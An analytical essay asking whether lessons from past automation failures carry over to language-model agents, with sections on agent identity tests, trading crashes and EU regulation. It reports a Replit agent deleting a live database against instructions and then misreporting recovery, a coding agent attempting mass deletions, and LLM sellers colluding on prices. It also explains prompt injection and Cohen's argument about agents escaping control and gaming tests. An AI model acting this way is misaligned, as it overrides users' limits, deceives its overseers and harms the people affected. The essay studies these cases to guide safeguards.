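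This last point applies equally to AlphaGo, whose networks also transform arrays of numbers. A cell-by-cell description of a brain would leave out beliefs too. Describing a system in terms of goals can help us predict it, as it does with AlphaGo, without adding any mechanism. Learning by imitation doesn't distinguish language-model agents from AlphaGo either, since AlphaGo also began by imitating people.

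The three categories also depend partly on how a system appears to people. A recommender that learns to bring users back over many visits may give no impression of agency, because nobody sees it plan, while a chatbot gives a strong one just by saying "I'll look into that". Gardner and Baulin rightly warn that fluent language can mislead us about what a system is. This is a reason to look for better evidence than appearance, but it doesn't show that the system has no agency.

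### Repeated runs and reworded requests

Perrier and Bennett's claims about identity are easier to test than claims about self-production. Their follow-up, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), turns the conditions into scores. To score consistency, they ask an agent the same question in several wordings and calculate the fraction of pairs of answers that agree. Five wordings give ten pairs, so if four answers agree and the fifth differs, six pairs agree and the score is 0.6.

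The researchers tested the scores on agents built with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments because the agents did not reliably state the name and role in their instructions, though the researchers note that a less strict matching rule could give a higher score. The agents also scored 0 for consistency in the experiment that focused on it.

But low identity scores did not reliably go with poor planning. Agents with tools planned well despite an identifiability score of 0. In another experiment, agents got perfect persistence scores with or without a memory-retrieval system, but chose and described their tools better without it. These are first results from one older model, but they give little support to the idea that an agent needs a stable account of itself to pursue a goal.

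*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task.

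They measured the consistency of outcomes as

C = (1/T) · Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of all runs. If one always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest, C is 1. If the other solves every task three times out of five, C is only 0.04. An agent that always fails also gets a 1, so the score says nothing about ability.

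Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The researchers turned off random sampling where the software allowed it, but results still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic. Agents tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

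For rewording, the score was the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. A fall from 80 to 72 per cent gives 0.9. Scores varied widely between models, and the latest models generally showed modest improvements. Surprisingly, most models handled real technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, better than reworded requests. The score may also understate sensitivity to wording, because an agent can fail different tasks after the rewording and still have the same overall accuracy.

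Newer models still show randomness and sensitivity to wording, although Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might do better. But their results don't show that older learners were steadier. The small reinforcement-learning network that played Pokémon Red beat the first gym leader in 99 per cent of runs and the next one in 27 per cent. By the formula for C, it would score about 0.96 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

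Uneven success also does not show that there was no single agent, since a student who solves a hard problem on three days out of five is the same student throughout. A change in the agent's aims between runs would count more directly against a single agent, but Rabanser and colleagues did not measure that.

### Whether an agent needs a lasting self

Newer systems have done more to weaken the premise about statelessness. The model still keeps nothing between calls, but the whole agent includes a record that the scaffold feeds back to the model. An agent needs some continuity to finish the long tasks in METR's tests, and newer agents can complete much longer tasks than older ones could.

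However, a record can keep behaviour continuous without settling who the agent is. In the simulated investment fund, some newer models continued the drift in GPT-4o mini's trading record, so the behaviour persisted although the model had changed. Perrier and Bennett could fairly cite this as an example of unclear identity. A company that needs to know which agent made a promise would benefit from logging the model, the instructions and the memory together.

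Someone who follows Dennett can reply that an agent doesn't need a lasting self. If attributing a goal to a system helps us predict it for the length of a task, then it has that goal for that long. AlphaGo has no account of who it is, but its attempts to win are no less predictable. Perrier and Bennett answer that identity matters when the stakes are high, but this is a reason to want stable agents, and an unstable agent may still be an agent. Their evidence is still relevant on Dennett's view, because if a harmless rewording changes what a system does, attributing a goal to it predicts its behavior less well, so it has the goal to a lower degree.

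Perrier and Bennett treat agency as a matter of degree in their first paper, and in the follow-up they propose to measure the "partial agency" of language-model agents. An agency profile could therefore include continuity and consistency as further dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* already lists consistency and robustness to rewording as separate measures. AlphaGo would probably score higher than a language-model agent on consistency and lower on underspecification, so by Dung's rule neither would have more agency overall. Both would score zero on self-production.

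Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would object that such a profile hides a categorical difference. They argue that we rely on machines but trust agents, and that a system that only resembles an agent still needs fail-safes. But people also use fail-safes with agents they don't fully trust, such as new employees. How much to trust a system depends on scores such as how consistently it follows instructions, and a company could set minimum scores without deciding whether the system is an agent.

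## Do lessons from past automation failures carry over?

Engineers and regulators added fail-safes to automatic systems long before anyone built an agent on a language model. Whether these agents differ from older systems in kind or only in degree doesn't settle whether the old fail-safes will work for them. They may need some of the same fail-safes even if they differ in kind, and stronger ones even if they don't. A motorcycle, unlike a bicycle, has an engine, but it still needs brakes, and a bicycle's would be too weak.

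A lesson from a past automation failure carries over to a language-model agent when the causes of that failure are also present in the agent and the old remedy acts on them. It carries over in part when the remedy acts on only some of the causes, or works only in some deployments. It doesn't carry over when the remedy relies on something the agent lacks.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They then recovered almost as fast. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the official summary from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets.

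According to the regulators' account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual-fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

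High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They soon resold contracts, often to one another, and every resale added to the volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that this higher volume made the program sell faster.

A simple model shows how this can get out of hand. Let V_t be the number of contracts traded in minute t, B the trading that has nothing to do with the sale, and k the number of extra trades that follow each contract the program sells. Then

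V_t = B + 0.09 · (1 + k) · V_{t−1}

If k is 0, volume settles at about 1.1 times B. At k = 5, it settles at about 2.2 times B, and the program sells twice as fast. Above about k = 10, volume never settles and the selling keeps accelerating. The model leaves out prices, and the values of k are only illustrative, but it shows how programs that each work as designed can be unstable together.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate for CME, which runs the exchange, that prices fell 12.75 index points in about half a second. An automatic control then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but the exchange executed none. When trading resumed, prices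 steadied and soon began to recover.

The pause probably did little to slow the selling program, because five seconds without trades hardly change a one-minute total. It more likely helped by giving buyers time to place orders. But the pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. The SEC later worked with the exchanges on rules that pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far.

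No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. Researchers still disagree about the seller's part. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that none of the seller's orders were designed to execute immediately, but a later study found that about half were. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no one culprit.

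### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, explains how. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

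In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on its eight SMARS servers. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, that server received orders with the switch on and ran the old Power Peg code, which kept trading because it had no working counter. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of this trading.

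Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted positions first built up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and Knight ended up with bets on rising and falling prices that totalled about $6.65 billion. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made it worse because those servers also began to run Power Peg. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

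A 2010 rule already required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

SMARS had a high degree of one characteristic of agency that Chan and colleagues list, directness of impact, but almost no underspecification or long-horizon planning, which are also on their list. So a system doesn't have to be very agentic to lose a lot of money quickly. A language-model agent that acts just as directly can cause the same sort of loss, regardless of its other abilities.

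### Halts and limits for language-model agents

A language model usually takes seconds to produce an action, far longer than a trading program takes. But a single action can start a script that performs thousands of operations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which the company's coding agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a shared computer system). The agent had also queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from unfinished training jobs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

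Caps on deletions, spending or messages work like the limits that Knight failed to enforce. They carry over with little change because they stop the harm whether the cause is an old piece of code or a misguided plan. As a sort of circuit breaker, Claude Code's automatic mode also goes back to asking the user to approve each action after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. SMARS had no procedure for halting when its own activity became abnormal.

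Deciding when to halt an agent is harder than deciding when to halt a market. An exchange records every trade it executes and can monitor the price, but no single number shows that an agent has gone wrong. Deleting a thousand files, for example, may be what the user asked for. An agent with an open action space can also work through services run by many companies, none of which sees everything the agent does.

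Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who governs the agents. A single organisation that runs every agent can stop them all. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents. The open internet has no central authority, and a failure can arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. The markets of 2010 were closest to the shared platform, and even there a pause in one market did not protect the others. The lesson about halts therefore carries over only in part, because halts become less effective as agents act across more organisations.

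*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues that researchers focus too much on individual models and overlook behaviour that emerges when agents interact. The flash crash supports this, since testing the selling program alone would not have revealed the feedback loop. Trading programs affected one another only through orders and prices, but language-model agents can also exchange plans, as those at OpenAI did in July 2026. Tests of interacting language-model agents therefore have to cover more ways for a problem to spread.

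### People who supervise automatic systems

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate. One of these is watching the machine. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Another is taking over when something goes wrong. These are the hardest situations to handle, and operators face them with skills that have declined from lack of practice while the machine did the work.

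The loss of Air France flight 447 is a well-known example. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. The crew did not recognise the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigators noted in their 2012 final report that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

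Many users supervise coding agents by approving commands one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and the company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates do not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. We need to know how many dangerous commands people catch.

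Anthropic's August article reports an experiment on this question. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

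Bainbridge would have predicted the fall, but the low starting point suggests fatigue is not the whole explanation. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since the article announces an automatic alternative to manual approval.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 943. The check did less well in another test, where it missed 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working properly,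 and companies that use one model to check another have to answer the same question.

People may be better at reviewing plans than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents but only 3 per cent of permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but it does not show that they catch dangerous mistakes more often, because someone can reject a plan simply to get a different design.

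Experienced users also supervise agents differently. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, writes that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. The study, reprinted by the Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and intervene more often when something looks wrong. This is closer to how pilots supervise an autopilot, so it also depends on people continuing to watch.

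The warning against relying on people to catch rare dangers therefore carries over, but the lesson about taking control does so only in part. A user can usually stop a coding agent and think for an hour, while the crew of flight 447 had minutes and could not pause the aircraft. But after an agent has worked alone overnight, its user may not know what it changed, and stopping it halfway through a database update may leave the data inconsistent. Users would need readable records and a way to undo changes, as well as practice in doing the work themselves.

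### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Simple learning programs can also cause harm without a malfunction or an inattentive supervisor. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. In each round, a program chose one of 15 prices after observing the prices in the previous round. It then updated its estimate of how good that choice had been:

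Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the previous pair of prices, a is the new price, r is the profit, s′ is the new pair of prices, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ = 0.95 is the discount factor. With two sellers, each program had to learn only 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 values.

Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was about 1.47 and gave each a profit of 0.223 per round. The price that maximised their joint profit was about 1.92 and gave each 0.337. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

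Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The sellers typically reached values between 0.7 and 0.9. A value of 0.85 corresponds to a profit of about 0.32.

Under the demand formula in the study, a seller that undercut the other by lowering its price from 1.92 to 1.60 would raise its profit for one round from 0.337 to about 0.41. But if the other seller responded with competitive prices, the first would lose about 0.11 in each following round, more than its one-time gain of 0.07. The programs learned to respond in roughly this way. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds. Nobody had programmed this response, and the sellers could communicate only through their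 prices.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which makes the experiment less realistic. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that such prices can result from programs exploring too little rather than from a sophisticated strategy. But there is some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from price patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

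Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into a similar simulated market. In each round, an agent received the recent market history and notes it had written earlier, then chose a price. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, without training in that market. Their prompts told them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest working together. When a version of the prompt reminded them that lower prices usually sell more, they set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans helped the researchers trace the high prices partly to concern about starting a price war.

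| | Calvano and colleagues | Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Q-learning program | GPT-4 with a prompt and notes |
| Knowledge at the start | None about markets | What GPT-4 learned from text |
| Time to reach high prices | Hundreds of thousands of rounds | At most 300 rounds |
| Main influence on the result | Learning settings and γ | Wording of the prompt |

Later studies have extended the result to other settings. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and tended to divide the markets among themselves. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated sellers were more likely to collude when they could message each other.

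The Q-learners and the GPT-4 agents both pursue profit over many rounds, which is the main reason they avoid undercutting rivals. A seller that cared only about the current round would have no reason not to undercut. Competition law works badly against both because it generally targets agreements between sellers, and neither kind of seller made one.

A technical remedy could carry over better. A regulator could run a company's pricing software in a simulated market, cut a competitor's price and observe whether the software punishes the cut. The result holds for a Q-learner as long as its 3,375 stored values stay the same, but for a language-model agent it holds only for the prompt and model tested, and a company could change either in a minute. The remedy therefore carries over in part, but regulators would have to repeat the test often or monitor actual prices.

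### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's production, or live, database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he tried it and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's and Masad's posts, so outsiders can't reconstruct every step.

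Separating test systems from live ones is an old lesson, and Knight had already failed to do this nine months before its large loss. In October 2011, after a weekend test of its emergency systems, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for changing only that system instead of broadly reviewing its defences against erroneous orders.

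This lesson carries over fully. The Replit agent could delete live data because it had access to the live database. If it had been working on a separate copy, with no permission to change the original, the same command would have destroyed only test data, whatever had led the agent to issue it. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a similar case, in which an agent attempted migrations (structural changes) on a production database.

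Lemkin's instruction and Knight's $2 million limit were both weak because no software enforced them. An instruction in a prompt makes an action less likely, but withholding the permission it requires makes it impossible through that route. Companies should therefore put any rule that protects something irreplaceable into the permissions as well as the prompt.

The agent's false statement about recovery is a less familiar problem. Knight's staff did not act on accurate warnings, whereas Lemkin got a confident but wrong answer from the same system that had done the damage. A database log can also be misleading, but it does not normally contain an explanation invented in response to a question. People who investigate a failure should therefore check records that the agent cannot write to before they rely on its account.

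### Failures without a close precedent

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or e-mail that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's request. The closest older case is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

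A language model has no such reliable boundary. It receives both the user's request and the web page as tokens, and has to infer which instructions to follow. Developers can rebuild part of the separation around the model. In Claude Code, the system that checks the agent's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the pages the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in a page can't influence the check directly, though the agent still reads it. People can manipulate older systems too. Fake clicks, for example, change what a recommender shows, but they can't give it a new task in words.

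Agents can also misread a goal stated in ordinary language. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's code. Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user asked it to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find a particular user, so it gave another user the name it was looking for.

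Older programs also produced results that nobody wanted, but generally by following instructions exactly. Knight's old code ran just as its engineers had left it. The traditional remedy is a more exact specification, such as a list of every branch to delete. But the user would then be doing much of the work, and agents are useful because they can act on underspecified requests. Managers have more relevant experience than programmers, because employees misread requests too. A new employee who isn't sure which files to delete should ask first, and an agent can have the same rule for actions that it can't undo. Even then, someone has to judge whether a request covers an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automatic check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved.

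Finally, many companies can build their agents on one model, and those agents can all share its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies will have one on a typical day, and almost never more than 30. If all the failures come from the same fault in the model, no company will have one on 99 per cent of days, and all 1,000 will on the remaining 1 per cent. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases, but insurers and emergency staff would find the second much harder to handle.

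Older software could also have faults that affected many users at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and a single feed recommender can affect millions of people. But CrowdStrike's software did the same job on every machine, while one language model may write code for a bank and answer patients' questions for a clinic, so a fault could appear in fields where nobody is looking for it. Releasing a new model to a few users first, as Knight meant to do with its code, would expose faults that appear quickly but could miss one that depends on an unusual combination of words. Retraining a model to remove one fault can also change its behaviour elsewhere.

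### The lessons compared

The last column gives the feature of agency that most affects whether each lesson carries over.

| Lesson | Does it carry over? | Feature of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce limits on the size and number of actions automatically | Yes | Directness of impact |
| Keep test systems apart from live ones and withhold unneeded permissions | Yes | Directness of impact |
| Don't rely on a person to catch rare dangers among routine approvals | Yes | Directness of impact |
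| Halt everything when activity becomes abnormal | In part: no one can halt every service an agent might use | Open action space |
| Keep people able to take over | In part: there is usually more time, but the unfinished work is harder to understand | Long-horizon planning |
| Test whether pricing software punishes price cuts | In part: a new prompt or model can change the result | Long-horizon planning |
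| Release changes in stages to expose shared faults | In part: some faults appear only in unusual tasks or wording | Generality |
| Keep commands separate from data | No: the model receives both as text, so developers can separate them only outside it | Generality |
| Prevent mistakes by specifying every step | No: the user would have to do the work that the agent is for | Underspecification |

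## Where rules and surveys draw the line

Before a regulator can require limits, halts or staged releases, it has to decide which systems to cover. Systems can be more or less agentic, but a legal duty either applies or doesn't. Speed limits have the same problem. A car at 51 km/h is barely more dangerous than one at 49, but with a limit of 50, drivers know in advance what they may do and the police have something to measure.

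A line in the wrong place puts duties on harmless systems or leaves harmful ones without any. Suppose a duty costs C for each system and would prevent a harm of size H that otherwise occurs with probability p. The duty is worth its cost when

p · H > C, or p > C / H

If C is €200,000 and H is €20 million, the duty should start when p reaches 1 per cent. If H is €20 billion, it should start at 1 in 100,000. Two regulators can therefore agree about how agentic a system is and still set very different thresholds. They also need a proxy for p, because they can't observe it directly. Traffic laws use speed as a proxy for danger. For AI, lawmakers and researchers have used the number of users, the amount of computation spent on training and the user's role, among others.

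### Levels for cars and for software agents

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person has to take over when the car signals. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, but the car can drive itself only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 has no such restriction.

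When a car moves from level 2 to level 3, the job of watching the road passes from the person to the car, though the car doesn't have to drive much better. This matters when a court has to decide who is to blame for a crash. The manufacturer sets the level by what it designed the system to do, so a good level 2 system could drive more smoothly than a poor level 3 one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of autonomy follow this scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar one for software agents, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An inspector can easily check whether software waits for approval. But the approver's role may mean little in practice, as when Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

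### Lines in European law

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, doesn't define an agent. Article 3 defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat this phrase as a low minimum, although its wording suggests a scale. Under the guidelines, a system has enough autonomy even if a person supplies every input, as long as the person doesn't also specify the exact output.

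The requirement to infer excludes more. The Commission leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote, which presumably includes the thermostat. It also leaves out a chess program that searches ahead and evaluates positions without having learned from data. AlphaGo would count as an AI system because it learned to evaluate positions, and so would a recommender that learned to predict the next click. The definition therefore excludes a program that plans many moves ahead and covers one that doesn't plan at all. It is a poor guide to agenticness because it mostly separates learned behaviour from hand-written rules.

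The line is also blurred because the same guidelines count expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques. In *EU*, lawyers at Linklaters call the definition opaque and think the Commission's guidance made it even less clear.

Mistakes at this stage have fairly minor consequences because, according to the European Commission, the AI Act will impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. Any duties depend mainly on how a system is used. The Act prohibits some practices and places heavier duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment. The high-risk duties will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

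Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that this rule doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with other machines. A simple chatbot may therefore need a notice while a far more agentic system does not, which makes sense for a rule against misleading people.

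The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition includes no condition about goals, planning or tools. Within this group, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this figure as

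training operations ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.5×10¹³ ≈ 3.6×10²⁵, well above the line.

These rules cover language-model agents without giving them their own category. According to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note that uses "brokers" to mean agents, the European Commission has confirmed that the Act fully covers them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, attributes the same view to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. The Commission has described its thinking on regulating agents as preliminary.

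For recommenders, the more important law is the Digital Services Act of 2022, which bases a platform's duties on its size. Online platforms, except small ones, must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms of equal size have the same duties whether their recommender ranks items by the predicted next click or learns to bring people back over months. This makes sense if the main worry is how many people a feed affects, but it means a small platform can use the second, more agentic kind of recommender with fewer duties.

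### A class of agents to prohibit

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. The host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read out their definition of such an agent in an interview with Cohen: an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

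Cohen and colleagues' reason is that people sometimes withhold the reward a system aims to maximise. If the system plans far better than humans do, it may find that it can get more reward by removing people's control over it. They argue that other long-term goals create a similar incentive, since people who control a system can stop it from reaching its goal. Cohen accepts that some agents of this kind would be safe, even "magnificent", but says that nobody yet understands how to build the safe ones.

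Cohen and colleagues also doubt that tests would reveal the danger, because a sufficiently capable system that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until its release. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen worked, adds that a test giving the system a real chance to escape might let it do so. The incidents of 2026 illustrate this second problem, because agents reached outside systems during tests. They give less support to the doubt about whether tests reveal danger, since those tests did reveal unwanted behaviour, though in systems that may be much less capable than the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

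The proposal draws its line by both kind and degree. An algorithm's design determines whether it belongs to the class, and its capability determines whether the prohibition applies. In the interview, Cohen suggested using the amount of training computation as a crude measure of capability, but he did not settle on a figure. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, and he accepted that the rule would also stop some harmless systems.

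He accepts this because of the inequality p > C / H. If the harm H is human extinction, even a small probability p justifies a large sacrifice C. But the same reasoning could justify prohibiting almost anything whose risk nobody can rule out, so the case depends on the argument that these agents have an incentive to escape control.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) shares the aim but rejects training computation as the measure, because much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation it uses while working on a task. That computation is also hard to measure, since many copies can run in parallel and agents can store results and reuse them later. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions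 have very low risk, then sequences of up to T have low risk, and a regulator can allow them.

This resembles sorites reasoning, in which one more grain never matters. However, each step goes only from "very low" risk to "low", so the regulator needs new evidence before allowing a longer sequence. One weakness of the rule is that it counts actions without considering their size, and one command can delete thousands of files. A recommender that fills millions of feeds without approval also takes far more actions in a row than a coding agent, although Osogami is concerned with extinction risk from advanced planners.

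### Surveys and guidance on agents

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 products available at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates. To qualify, a system had to meet four conditions for agency:

- *Autonomy*: it can do most of a task independently, though it may still need a person for critical decisions.
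- *Goal complexity*: it accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- *Environmental interaction*: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- *Generality*: it can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

It also had to be a public product usable for general purposes without software-engineering skills. Finally, it had to meet at least one measure of significance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Claude Code qualifies because it can do general tasks by writing code, but the researchers consider GitHub Copilot too narrow.

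The 2024 *AI Agent Index* used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics and included 67 systems. It left out systems without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could search the web. The new edition replaces goal-directedness with goal complexity and adds generality. This makes AlphaGo less likely to qualify, because it is highly goal-directed but does poorly on both new conditions.

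In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the framework's working definition and describes the framework as apparently the only formal one of its kind, adding that the United States had not introduced one. The framework acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but says that agents usually plan with some independence and take actions over several steps "to achieve a user-defined goal". The phrase "user-defined" fits language-model agents better than feed algorithms, because a platform's engineers, not its users, choose what a feed maximises.

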